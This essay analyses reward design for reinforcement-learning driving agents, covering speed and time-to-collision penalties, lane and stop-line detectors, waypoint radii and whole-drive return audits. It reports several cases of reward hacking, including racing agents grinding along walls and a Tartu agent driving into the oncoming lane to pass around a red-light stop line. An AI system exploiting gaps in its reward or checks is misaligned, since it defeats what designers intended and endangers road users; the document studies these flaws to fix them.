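Even when a speed reward peaks at the speed the designer wants, its details can shift the speed at which the best policy drives. In *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill (2025) trained a highway agent whose speed reward reaches 1 at 15 m/s. Below that speed, the reward falls linearly by 0.32 per m/s. Above it, the reward follows $e^{-(v-15)^2}$, which drops to 0.37 at 16 m/s and 0.02 at 17 m/s.

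That penalty is severe for large excesses but small just above 15 m/s. Driving 0.1 m/s too fast loses 0.01, while driving 0.1 m/s too slowly loses 0.03. By the formula, an agent that controls its speed to within about 0.2 m/s should aim slightly above 15 m/s, even though the designers describe speeds over 15 m/s as exceeding the limit. A less steady agent should aim below 15 m/s.

This reward has another corner at 12.5 m/s, the desired speed of the surrounding traffic. Keeping up with that traffic earns 0.2 and reaching 15 m/s earns 1, so the last 2.5 m/s add four fifths of the speed reward. Zhang and colleagues made this section steep because they wanted the agent to get out from behind slow vehicles.

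In Rowe and colleagues' self-play reward, keeping to the speed limit hardly depends on the penalty. The reward for moving along the lane is the same at every speed above 2.5 m/s, so driving faster helps only by reaching the goal sooner. During training, each step over the limit subtracts a random amount between 0 and 1, and reaching the goal adds 1, so at the top of that range a single step of speeding cancels the reward for the goal. For the finished agent, the penalty has a weight of zero and the simulator clips the car's speed at the limit.

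Training runs confirm the cruder predictions. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe three attempts at a speed reward in highway-env, a simple simulator of multi-lane roads. They first rewarded every second in which the car kept a positive speed. The agent learned to avoid collisions but drove too conservatively, as the formula predicts, since any speed above zero earned the full reward. They then rewarded accelerating or driving at top speed. When this reward was large, the agent only sped up and soon crashed. They settled on a reward of 0.5 per step, with a collision penalty of 1 and a bonus of 0.3 for the right-hand lane. They describe these behaviours in words and give no speed distributions.

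In *LA-RL*, which also uses highway-env, the speed reward starts at 20 m/s, and the formula puts the best speed on a clear road at 30 m/s. One baseline agent, trained for light traffic, averaged 19.996 m/s over drives of up to 60 s. An agent earns no speed reward at 20 m/s, so this average is not evidence that the agent was exploiting the cutoff.

The agent's other results suggest a different explanation for its average speed. It braked and accelerated very little, hardly ever changed lanes, and finished 94% of its drives without a crash, which *LA-RL* interprets as passive car-following. Slower traffic ahead or a lowest selectable speed of 20 m/s could produce the same average. In light traffic, the other agents' average speeds range from 21.6 to 26.1 m/s rather than clustering near that value, and the fastest agent completed only 4% of its drives.

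An average speed of 20 m/s doesn't show that an agent holds 20 m/s, because an agent that alternates between 15 and 25 m/s can have the same average. The prediction that agents settle exactly at a speed limit, or below it by a margin that depends on how steadily they drive, therefore rests on the derivation. Confirming it would require the distribution of speeds on open road before and after changing the limit.

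### Getting close without a TTC penalty

A time-to-collision (TTC) penalty applies only while the gap to another car is shrinking, so an agent can end up very close to that car in two ways without ever being penalized.

One way to satisfy a time-to-collision (TTC) cutoff is to follow the car ahead at equal speed, where TTC is infinite. Suppose a car is 5 m behind another and both are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), which is a headway of 0.17 s. The leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard a second later. By then the gap has shrunk to 2 m and the leader is 6 m/s slower, so the cars collide a third of a second later.

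In a simulator, such collisions may not happen, in which case they can't teach the agent to keep its distance. At this speed, an agent that reacts after one 0.1 s step travels 3 m before braking, so it needs only 3 m of extra room. It stops with 2 m to spare, and TTC never falls below 3.4 s during the emergency stop, so the agent gets no penalty with a cutoff of 2 or 3 s. The gap it learns reflects the simulator's reaction time and brakes, and a real vehicle with slower perception or worse tyres would need a larger one.

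The other way is to approach with TTC held exactly at the cutoff. Let $d$ be the gap and $T$ the cutoff. The closing speed is then $d/T$, so it falls in proportion to the gap:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}t} = -\frac{d}{T} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad d(t) = d_0\, e^{-t/T}$$

With a cutoff of 3 s and a starting gap of 30 m, the agent begins by closing at 10 m/s. The gap is 4.1 m after 6 s and 1.5 m after 9 s. TTC stays at 3 s throughout, so a penalty that starts below 3 s never applies. If the leader holds its speed, the manoeuvre also looks smooth, because the agent's braking eases from 3.3 m/s² at the start to 0.5 m/s² after 6 s. A penalty on harsh braking would affect only the first moments.

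A higher cutoff slows this approach, but the car can still end up just as close. Going from 30 m to 5 m takes about 1.8 times the cutoff, or 3.6 s with a cutoff of 2 s, 7.2 s with 4 s, and 12.5 s with 7 s.

If nothing else in the reward depends on distance, the best policy closes the gap while holding time-to-collision (TTC) at the cutoff, until the risk of a collision outweighs the progress still available. Closing the gap from 30 to 4.1 m brings a one-time gain of about 26 m of progress, and discounting makes that gain worth more the sooner it comes. Holding TTC at the cutoff is the fastest approach that avoids the penalty, because it uses the highest permitted closing speed at every gap.

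Even a small distance term can penalise tailgating at equal speed. Besides its TTC penalty, *LA-RL* subtracts 0.2 divided by the gap to the leader and 0.2 divided by the distance to the nearest vehicle. If the leader is the nearest vehicle, these terms total 0.08 per step at 5 m and 0.01 at 30 m. The penalty at 5 m is still weak, since the agent can gain the same amount by driving 0.8 m/s faster.

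### How the size of a TTC penalty varies between papers

Cutoffs for time to collision (TTC) vary widely, and so do the penalties applied below them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, found published thresholds from 1.5 to 5 s. They set theirs at 7 s based on recorded human driving, in which 10% of TTCs fell below that value. The SUMO framework adapts their formula with a cutoff of 2 s. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses a 4 s cutoff and a quadratic penalty. The table compares the penalties before weighting.

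| TTC | Zhu and colleagues: $\ln(\text{TTC}/7)$ | SUMO framework: $\ln(\text{TTC}/2)$ | Signalised intersections: $(\text{TTC}/4)^2 - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | −0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 s | −0.85 | 0 | −0.44 |
| 1 s | −1.95 | −0.69 | −0.94 |
| 0.1 s | −4.25 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

All three penalties start from zero at the cutoff, so, as with the hinge, whether the agent stays outside depends on the slope just inside. They differ most near a collision. The logarithm grows without bound as TTC approaches zero. The quadratic form is steepest at the cutoff and nearly flat at the end, so it changes by only 0.06 between 1 s and an imminent crash. This gives an agent already at 1 s little reason to brake, so the collision penalty of 50 has to provide the deterrent.

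None of these shapes affects the constant-TTC approach, which never enters the region where they differ.

### TTC or headway

Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC to headway on the basis of Vogel's 2003 comparison of the two. Four scenes test the argument that a small TTC always requires a response, while a small headway may be harmless. The last column gives the gap a car would need to avoid a collision if the leader suddenly braked at 6 m/s² and the car behind braked equally hard one second later.

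| Scene | Gap | TTC | Headway | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars at 30 m/s | 5 m | infinite | 0.17 s | 30 m |
| Constant-TTC approach after 6 s, leader at 20 m/s | 4.1 m | 3 s | 0.19 s | 26 m |
| A car at 25 m/s has just cut in, agent at 20 m/s | 10 m | infinite | 0.5 s | 1 m |
| Stationary queue ahead, agent at 30 m/s | 75 m | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 105 m |

The cut-in and the queue both support the argument for TTC. In the cut-in, the other driver created the short headway, the gap is already growing, and the agent has nothing to correct. A headway term would penalize the agent anyway and might teach it to brake for every car that merges ahead. In the queue case, the headway of 2.5 s is generous by any legal standard, yet the agent must brake at 6 m/s² immediately to stop in time. A headway cutoff of 1 s would not apply until the agent was 30 m from the queue, too late to stop.

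The argument as stated still holds in the two close-following scenes, since neither car needs to respond at once as long as the leader keeps its speed. In the constant-TTC approach, the urgency even declines, because avoiding the leader takes constant braking of 1.7 m/s² at the start but only 0.2 m/s² after 6 s. However, the damage that would follow if the leader braked has grown.

The preference for TTC makes sense for a warning system, which must detect when the driver has to act now. A reward also determines where the car drives for minutes at a time, so it has to account for what could happen if another road user acts. TTC with a cutoff cannot do that, and headway alone misses the stationary queue. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a continuous risk term "such as TTC or headway" together with a collision penalty. The table supports using both TTC and headway.

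Anyone who adds a headway term should check how headway is defined. The SUMO framework measures it to the leader's front, which includes the leader's length. With a 5 m long leader, the headway in the first scene is 0.33 s instead of 0.17 s. A cutoff copied from a paper that measures to the leader's rear would therefore allow a much shorter gap in SUMO.

### Measured following behaviour

The clearest measurements come from Zhu and colleagues, who used both terms. Their data were 1,341 episodes of one car following another for more than 15 s, recorded on a Californian motorway in afternoon traffic. They trained an agent on 70% of the episodes and tested it on the rest. The lead car repeated its recorded movements, and the agent controlled only its own acceleration.

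The reward combines a headway reward, the TTC penalty with its 7 s cutoff, and a small penalty for jerk. The headway reward is a smooth curve fitted to the human drivers' headways, which peaks at about 0.65 near 1.3 s and falls to 0.38 at 2 s and 0.07 at 0.5 s. In theory, an agent does best by staying at that peak without closing in on the vehicle ahead or jerking, which earns about 0.65 per step.

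The trained agent averaged 0.64. Its headways stayed between 1 and 2 s, while those of the human drivers ranged from 0 to 6 s. The agent therefore ended up where the derivation puts the formula's maximum. The headway term also fixes the reward's failure to discourage tailgating, because following 5 m behind another car at 30 m/s would earn almost none of the 0.65.

The results for the TTC cutoff itself are less direct. The lowest TTC was under 5 s in about 8% of the agent's episodes, compared with nearly 35% of the human ones. So either the penalty or the headway reward made close approaches rarer, but the agent's TTC still fell below the 7 s cutoff at times. Zhu and colleagues do not report a cluster at 7 s, and the formula gives no reason to expect one, because an agent that has settled at the headway with the highest reward is no longer closing in on the car ahead.

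Two other car-following studies show how easily one could mistake a TTC distribution for a cutoff effect. Both had agents follow lead vehicles recorded in Naples and compared the agents with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard car-following formula with no reward or learning.

*Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) simulated the agent and the IDM behind the same 15 leaders. The agent's lowest TTC was 1.99 s, and the IDM's was 2.04 s. The IDM has no reward, so the leaders' braking is enough to explain the agent's minimum without attributing it to a 2 s cutoff. Apart from some values around 2 s, the agent's TTCs were higher than the IDM's.

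In *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience* (2021), the lowest TTC was 0.48 s for a conventionally trained agent, 1.73 s for the human driver, 1.98 s for the IDM and 3.37 s for a modified agent trained in two stages. The modified agent's TTC values under 10 s clustered around 7 s. This could equally reflect a preferred TTC that the agent holds while closing in or a generally gentle driving style. Distinguishing between these explanations would require retraining the agent with a different cutoff and checking whether the cluster moved.

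None of these measurements shows an agent closing the gap while holding TTC at the cutoff, as in the constant-TTC calculation. The calculation proves that such a reward permits this and, if nothing else in the reward depends on distance, favours it. How often agents learn to do it in training is still an open question. They have to discover a precisely coordinated approach, and a headway term in the reward removes most of the incentive.

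### When an optimum at the cutoff is acceptable

An agent that drives at exactly 50 km/h in a 50 zone has found a boundary optimum, which is fine in good conditions. The speed is legal, other drivers expect it, and the designer would have chosen it. The headway peak of Zhu and colleagues is fine too, because they put it at the headway they wanted the car to keep.

A TTC cutoff has a different role. A designer who sets it at 3 s means that anything below 3 s is dangerous, not that 3 s is a good value to hold while closing in on another car. But the formula assigns the same zero penalty at 3.0 s as on an empty road.

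A designer can test a cutoff by imagining the agent at it for the entire drive, then varying everything the term leaves out. For the speed limit, that means rain, fog and dense traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise rewards that take the target speed from the limit alone, because the limit and the optimal speed both stay at 50 when visibility drops to 30 m. The TTC term omits the gap, and its cutoff fails as soon as the gap gets small. The lateral cutoffs in the next section need the same test.

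Legal headways fall between these cases. According to Zhu and colleagues, Germany recommends 1.8 s and fines drivers below 0.9 s, Swedish police use 1 s as their threshold for fines, and several American training programmes consider it hard to follow safely at less than 2 s. A reward with a step penalty at 0.9 s and a term that favours short gaps would make 0.9 s the best headway, or slightly more for an unsteady agent. At 30 m/s that is 27 m. The car would avoid fines in Germany but follow at half the recommended distance. A designer who wants the recommended distance has to put the cutoff at 1.8 s, even though German fines apply only below 0.9 s.

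## Lane edges, stop lines and waypoints: cutoffs drawn on the map

A speed cutoff compares two numbers, but to check whether a car has left its lane, run a red light or reached a waypoint, the simulator has to compare the car's shape with a line or circle on the map. The code that does this is called a detector, and the reward depends only on its output, which is a yes or no or a distance. Two manoeuvres with the same output receive the same reward, even if traffic law permits only one of them. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the detector, and it obeys the traffic rule only where breaking it would trigger the detector.

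### How a simulator decides that a car has crossed a line

A detector can test a single point, such as the car's centre, or the car's whole outline, which simulators represent as a rectangle called the bounding box. Waypoint tests use only distance and count a waypoint as reached when the agent comes within a set radius of it.

In Gigaflow, the self-play system whose reward the Tartu team adapted, the outline test counts a car as off the road if its centre or any of its four corners lies outside the road surface. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, note that these five points miss a car whose side hangs over the edge on a curve while its corners stay on the road, and a car that straddles a pedestrian island. To catch these cases, they added a row of points just outside the road edge and check whether any of them falls inside the car's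 rectangle. They also had to accept corners up to 15 cm off the surface, because their map files contained false gaps between lanes, some less than a millimetre wide.

In racing simulators, the choice of detector determines when a car counts as off the track. The reward in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) penalises the time that at least three tyres spend outside the track limits. GT Sophy, Sony's agent for the same game series, is penalised when even one tyre is outside, according to *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025). The table applies such detectors to an ordinary road, where a car 1.8 m wide drifts sideways, parallel to the markings, in a straight lane 3.5 m wide.

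| Detector | Offset of the car's centre when it triggers | Part of the car already over the marking |
|---|---|---|
| Any wheel over the marking | 0.85 m | None |
| Car's centre over the marking | 1.75 m | 0.9 m |
| Car's centre more than 2 m from the lane centre | 2.0 m | 1.15 m |
| Three wheels over the marking | 2.65 m | 1.8 m, the whole car |

An engineer can mix two of these detectors without noticing. The documentation for AWS DeepRacer, Amazon's platform for training small model race cars, describes one reward input that becomes false as soon as any wheel leaves the track and another that gives the distance from the track centre to the car's centre. A sample reward function uses the second input and gives the full reward as long as the car's centre is at least 5 cm inside the border. At that limit, a car more than 10 cm wide can have its outer wheels over the border and still get the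 full reward, even though the first input is already false.

### Cutting a corner inside a flat zone

Suppose the reward has no lateral penalty within 2 m of the lane centre and a large one beyond. In a 90-degree bend whose centre line has radius $R$, a car on the inner edge of this zone drives a shorter arc:

$$\frac{\pi}{2}R - \frac{\pi}{2}(R-2) = \pi \approx 3.1 \text{ m}$$

The distance saved is the same for a tight bend and a wide one. Simulators usually measure progress by projecting the car's position onto the centre line, so the car gets credit for the full length of the bend. With $R = 20$ m, it drives 28.3 m and gets credit for 31.4 m, which is 11% more progress per metre driven than a car in the middle of the lane.

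At low speed the inner edge is the best line because it is the shortest. When sideways acceleration limits the speed, the radius of the curve matters more than its length. A car can increase the radius by entering from the outer edge of the zone, touching the inner edge halfway round and leaving at the outer edge, which racing drivers call an out-in-out line. The next table compares the lines over the same stretch of road, from 9.7 m before the bend to 9.7 m after it. Each car holds the highest constant speed that keeps its sideways acceleration at or below 3 m/s², the comfort cutoff in the Tartu and Gigaflow rewards.

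| Line | Radius | Distance driven | Speed | Time | Progress earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centre | 20 m | 50.7 m | 7.7 m/s | 6.5 s | 50.7 m |
| Inner edge | 18 m | 47.6 m | 7.3 m/s | 6.5 s | 50.7 m |
| Out-in-out | 31.7 m | 49.7 m | 9.7 m/s | 5.1 s | 50.7 m |

*Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a car makes the most progress along the centre line by driving further inward at corners. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) rewarded this kind of progress, and their agent learned out-in-out lines that used the whole width of the track, without seeing a human drive. On one track it lapped in 75.9 s, compared with 76.1 s for the fastest of about 52,000 human players and 86.9 s for the game's built-in driver, which keeps a margin from the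 walls.

This is the skill the designers wanted on a racetrack, but on a two-way road the same line puts 1.15 m of the car into the oncoming lane in every bend. The reward is the same whether or not another vehicle is approaching, so only a collision term or a separate penalty for entering the oncoming lane would discourage the behavior.

If progress is measured by distance driven, the reward favours the outer edge instead. On a fixed route without discounting, a reward per metre driven counts an extra 3.1 m when the car takes the outer edge of each such bend.

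### Penalties that grow from the centre line

An alternative to a flat zone is a penalty that starts at the lane centre. In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) compared the two in a rally game, using an agent whose only inputs were the windscreen view and its own speed. In the formulas, $v$ is speed, $\alpha$ the angle between car and road, $d$ the distance from the middle of the road and $w$ the road's width.

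| Reward | Formula | Penalty inside the road |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reward by Mnih et al. | $v \cos\alpha$ | None |
| Distance | $v(\cos\alpha - d)$ | Grows from the centre |
| Margin | $v(\cos\alpha - \max(d - w/2,\ 0))$ | None up to the edge |
| Sigmoid | $v\left(\cos\alpha - \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-4(d-w/2)}}\right)$ | Close to zero, then steep near the edge |

With the earlier reward, the car slid along the guard rail. The rail runs parallel to the road, so a car sliding along it has the right heading and loses reward only by slowing down. That agent hit something 9.2 times per kilometre at an average speed of 106.3 km/h. With the distance reward, hits fell to 2.3 per kilometre and average speed fell to 91.4 km/h.

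Jaritz and colleagues remark that their cars do not follow a racing line through the inside of turns, because the network lacks anticipation and the car always tries to stay in the track centre. The reward formula alone could produce this. If $d$ is in metres, a car 1 m from the centre earns nothing at any speed, and one 2 m from the centre loses as much as it would earn in the middle. A lack of anticipation is harder to confirm. According to the settings that Knox and colleagues list, the rally agent's rewards have a half-life of 2.3 s. That is not much shorter than the 3.8 s of the Gran Turismo agent of Fuchs and colleagues, which learned to set up its corners from the outside. The comparison is loose, though, because the Gran Turismo agent also received the curvature of the track ahead as an input.

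Of the three new rewards, the margin version, with its flat zone, performed worst. Jaritz and colleagues suspect that a partly constant function suits gradient-based training less well. AWS similarly says that its own flat sample reward leaves the agent to find the best path but probably takes longer to train. The sigmoid version puts almost no penalty on most of the road, yet it did better than the margin version. With $d$ in metres, its penalty is only 0.02 at 1 m inside the road edge and 0.5 at the edge itself. A designer who wants the car to choose its own line may therefore need only a softer edge rather than a pull towards the centre. Jaritz and colleagues did not compare the lines that the three agents drove, so it is unknown whether the margin agent cut corners.

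Designers still expect cars to drive close to the lane edge. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a lane-following agent with a penalty for driving close to the lane boundary, and lists "boundary-hugging" among the behaviours the reward should suppress. Every agent in the study used the same reward, so it doesn't measure how often cars hug the boundary without the penalty.

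### Walls and track limits in racing games

Wall contact is the best documented of these exploits. When Fuchs and colleagues rewarded progress alone, their agents did not brake for sharp curves but ground along the walls. The wall turned the car, and friction slowed it less than braking would have. With a fixed penalty for contact, the agents either ignored the penalty or braked to a standstill, depending on its size. The penalty that worked grows with the square of the car's speed, so it is small for a light touch at low speed and large for a fast impact.

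Later Gran Turismo rewards kept a wall penalty. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport* uses the same speed-squared form and says that it stops the agent from saving time by hitting walls. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) includes one to discourage the agent from using barriers to change direction quickly. Both papers are stating the penalty's purpose; the observations of agents exploiting barriers come from Fuchs and colleagues and from the rally game with guard rails.

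Track limits without a wall need a separate penalty, since nothing slows a car that cuts across the grass or a painted run-off area. The three-tyre penalty multiplies the time outside the limits by the car's speed, so it is proportional to the distance driven outside. If its weight is too low, the agent can still gain by taking a shortcut. *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024) counts progress only on the racing surface and adds a penalty that grows with the square of speed. It sets the track edge so that all four tyres must stay inside the white lines, but widens it wherever human drivers had used more room. This allows a fair comparison with those drivers, but it also lets the agent exceed the white lines in the same places.

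### The stop line that covered one lane

The Tartu study contains the clearest case of an agent exploiting the difference between what a detector registers and what a traffic rule requires. Sisask and colleagues put 32 agents at a time into a 200 m square of the city's road network, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians who cross on fixed paths. Traffic lights are off in half of the episodes. In the rest, each light changes at random intervals of 0.5 to 10 seconds. Each agent receives 0.25 per waypoint and loses up to 1 for crossing a red stop line. The penalty for hitting a vehicle or the road edge is up to 1 at standstill and larger at speed. The agent also receives small rewards at every step for a central position and the right direction.

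Two small networks of about 600,000 parameters each trained for eight to ten days on one processor. The Deep Sets network collected 630 years of simulated driving, and the Transformer collected 57. Both were then tested in CARLA with every penalty weight at its maximum. The table gives their red-light violations on three sets of routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* specifies that such counts are per kilometre.

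| Routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| LAV | 1.12 | 3.66 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 0.18 | 2.82 | 0.04 |

To find out why, Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's violations by hand. In about 84% of them, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. Their training simulator would not have penalised these cars, because it penalises a car whose bounding box touches the stop line while the light is red, but CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red.

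Real enforcement can use yet another definition. According to *What is running a red light?* from Prince George's County, Maryland, cameras there record cars that enter the intersection after the light has turned red, but a driver already in the intersection when it changes has not run the light. A car with only its front half in the intersection would have committed a violation in CARLA, but not in the Tartu simulator and probably not in Maryland.

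The remaining 16% were cases of reward hacking. On the Tartu map, a stop line spans only the lane that enters the intersection. The agent steered into the oncoming lane, passed the end of the line and drove through the red light without touching the line.

The formula shows why this is attractive. With the weights at their maximum, the penalty is 1 for crossing the red line and 0.025 per step, or 0.25 per second, for driving against the direction of a lane. A two-second detour therefore incurs half the penalty of crossing the line. In training the detour penalty was often even smaller, because half of the agents had a direction weight no larger than a tenth of the maximum. For them, two seconds in the oncoming lane incurred a penalty of at most 0.05. Whether the detour also gives a higher return than waiting for green depends on the discount factor and how long the light stays red.

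Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through an intersection on a red light, whichever lane the car came from. The penalty needs to depend on when the car entered. Otherwise it would also penalize cars that entered on green and are still clearing the intersection, which could teach them to stop in the middle of it.

They are puzzled that Gigaflow ran so few red lights, since as far as they can tell it modelled lights and penalties in much the same way. The mismatch between detectors does not fully explain the difference. If the 110 cases are typical, the Transformer drove round a stop line about once every two or three kilometres, far more often than Gigaflow committed red-light violations of any kind.

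Neither the length of red lights nor the penalty for wrong-way driving explains the difference between Gigaflow and Tartu. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped Gigaflow's red phases at 10 seconds so that impatience would not make running a light worthwhile, but the Tartu lights have the same cap. Gigaflow's penalty for wrong-way driving, with its weights at their maximum, is about 0.28 per second at 10 m/s, against 0.25 in Tartu. Gigaflow also trained on distorted copies of CARLA's own maps, with a network ten times as large and 1.6 billion km of driving, and its stop lines may have a different shape. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

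Sisask and colleagues left stop signs out of the reward, mainly because the Tartu map does not distinguish them from yield signs. In 63 constructed scenarios, two cars approached a junction on a collision course, one of them behind a stop or yield line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one scenario, so the lines had almost no effect on who went first. The agents had learned to avoid each other, which the reward covers.

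### Lateral offset and off-road events follow the parameters

The same study measured how closely cars follow the lane position their reward favours. Each agent's lane-centre term peaked at a randomly drawn offset of up to 0.3 m to either side of the true centre. In the last tenth of training, the cars' actual offsets were close to the drawn ones. They fell short only near 0.3 m to the right, probably because the road edge left too little room.

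This is strong evidence that a peak on the map works as the formula predicts, since the offset was random and the agents were otherwise comparable. But the offset can have side effects. Gigaflow has a similar parameter, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that an agent biased to the right tends to choose the left lane, where it is further from the road boundary.

The off-road penalty behaves differently. Agents with a very low weight hit the road edge more often, but the frequency stopped falling above a weight of 0.25, even though hitting the edge also ends the drive at weights of 0.5 and above. Sisask and colleagues suggest that agents gain little from hitting the edge. If so, a modest penalty is enough to remove the incentive, and the remaining events are mistakes that a larger penalty does not prevent.

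Tests in Waymax fit this reading. With the penalty at its maximum, the agents still drove close to the edge, where the reward formula has no penalty until contact. Of 56 failures the team examined, 18% happened when the car drove too close to the edge and hit it. In another 14%, the car steered away too sharply and its rear end swung into the edge. An agent that looks only at its distance from the edge would miss the second kind of failure, which depends on the car's length and steering angle.

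### Waypoint radii

A waypoint rewards the car for coming within a set radius of a point on the route. The radius determines how closely the car has to follow the route, and in training it ranges from 1 to 3 m in Tartu and from 2 to 12 m in Gigaflow. If lanes are 3.5 m wide and the waypoint is in the middle of one, a car centred in the next lane is just outside a 3 m radius. At 4 m the agent can collect the waypoint from the next lane, and at 12 m from three lanes away, including from oncoming lanes. In a bend, the car can cut inside the waypoint by up to the full radius, so a 3 m radius is more permissive than the 2 m flat zone above.

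Cusumano-Towner and colleagues observed this effect in their agent, which changed lanes to get closer to a goal only when the radius was small enough to require it. Their final goal has a second cutoff, a speed below 3 m/s, so the agent cannot collect it while driving past. Intermediate waypoints have no speed cutoff.

With a small radius, stopped traffic can keep the car from reaching a waypoint. The Tartu agents left the planned route on 45% of the CARLA runs, often in this situation. In the example that Sisask and colleagues show, the car began to turn right towards the waypoint, then went back to the main road. The tests used a 3 m radius. A larger one might have let the car collect the waypoint from beside the queue, but it would also have rewarded driving past in the wrong lane. CARLA itself ends a route only once the car is more than 30 m from it.

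A waypoint is also worth 0.25 no matter how early the car gets into position. In 128 scenarios where a car began in the wrong lane for its turn, the Transformer reached the correct lane in all but one. For left turns, it changed lanes only one to three seconds before turning, which a driver would consider late.

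## Testing a reward on whole drives, before and after training

Comparing the returns of whole drives shows how the reward terms add up, and reveals mistakes that analysing each cutoff separately would miss. For example, a speed reward of 0.5 per step cancels a collision penalty of 10 after 20 steps. Many of these comparisons need only a calculator and can be done before training.

### Ranking three drives

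Knox and colleagues audited published rewards by comparing three drives. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination; in the second, it stays parked; in the third, it arrives safely. Almost anyone would rank the safe arrival best and the crash worst, and the returns should follow the same order. In a later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this kind of comparison the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward.

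The calculation adds up every term over the drive, including any penalty the parked car receives as time passes. It requires assumptions about speed and route length. Knox and colleagues chose values that favour the reward, assuming that the car earns as much positive reward as it can and avoids unnecessary penalties until the crash. Where a paper gave too little information about the route, they assumed 1 km. They left out discounting, which they regard as an aid to learning and not part of the task. Repeating the sums with the discount factor used in training would help predict what an agent will learn.

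The survey covers 19 papers and examines ten closely. Returns could be calculated for nine of the ten, but not for the paper by Huegle et al., in which a collision appears to be impossible. The nine include the original CARLA paper by Dosovitskiy et al., an intersection agent by Isele et al., LeTS-Drive, which drives among pedestrians, and agents by Liang et al. and Wang et al. The last column of the table is a further calculation from the same figures.

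| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival | Collision penalty | Smallest penalty that puts the crash last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy et al., 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 0.00002 | 501 |
| Liang et al., 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | 100 | 17,000 |
| Jaritz et al., 2018 (racing game) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | none | 532,980 |
| Chen et al., 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 | 10 | 662 |
| Min et al., 2019 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 | 10 | 684 |
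| Wang et al., 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | 50 | 3,936 |
| Toromanoff et al., 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | 1 | 575 |
| Isele et al., 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.9 |
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 2,326 | 104 |

Seven of the nine rewards score a drive that crashes halfway along the route above one in which the car stays parked. Most of them give the agent reward at every step for speed or progress, and the total over half a route is many times larger than the collision penalty.

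Arrival scores highest in all nine, so the wrong order does not mean that the agent will crash on purpose. The order matters when the car cannot arrive. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a lane blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human would wait, but if the reward subtracts something for every step without progress, these deductions eventually add up to more than the collision penalty, and driving into the obstacle scores better than waiting. This conclusion follows from the formula, not from observing a trained agent.

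Where the crash happens can also change the result. Under Toromanoff et al.'s formula, a car driving at the desired 30 km/h earns 1.2 per metre, so a drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked unless the crash happens in the first 21 m. This reward would pass a test that used only early crashes.

The surveyed rewards date from 2017 to 2020, but the Town07 reward of 2025 has the same problem. A car parked in the middle of its lane earns at most 80 per step, and the episode ends after 10 seconds with a penalty of 50. A car that drives correctly earns at least 90 per step, and the penalty for a collision is also 50. So a car that drives well for more than 10 seconds and then crashes scores higher than one that stays parked.

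### The crash risk at which driving and parking score the same

A reward can rank the three drives correctly and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point. Suppose a car arrives with probability $p$ and crashes halfway otherwise. At the indifference point, its expected return equals that of the parked car:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrival}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

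Rearranging gives the number of arrivals per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrival}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

The crashed car also covers half a route. On a route of length $L$, the distance driven per collision is therefore

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

A car that crashes less often than this earns more by driving than by staying parked.

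In Isele et al., the agent gains 1 for crossing an intersection, and loses 10 for a collision and 0.01 at every 0.2 s step. The crossing is about 20 m long and takes 4 s, or 20 steps.

- Arrival: $1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8$
- Crash after 10 steps: $-10 \times 0.01 - 10 = -10.1$
- Parked until the 20 s time limit: $-100 \times 0.01 = -1$

A car that crashes in about one of every six attempts scores the same as one that never sets off. This corresponds to $9.1 / 1.8 = 5.06$ arrivals per crash, an arrival probability of $p = 0.835$, and 0.11 km driven per collision.

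The time limit affects this result as much as the penalty does. In scenes where buildings or other objects block the view, Isele et al. allow 60 s instead of 20, so the parked car loses 3. With everything else unchanged, the number of arrivals per crash needed to match the parked car falls to 1.87, which means the car can crash in more than a third of its attempts and still do as well.

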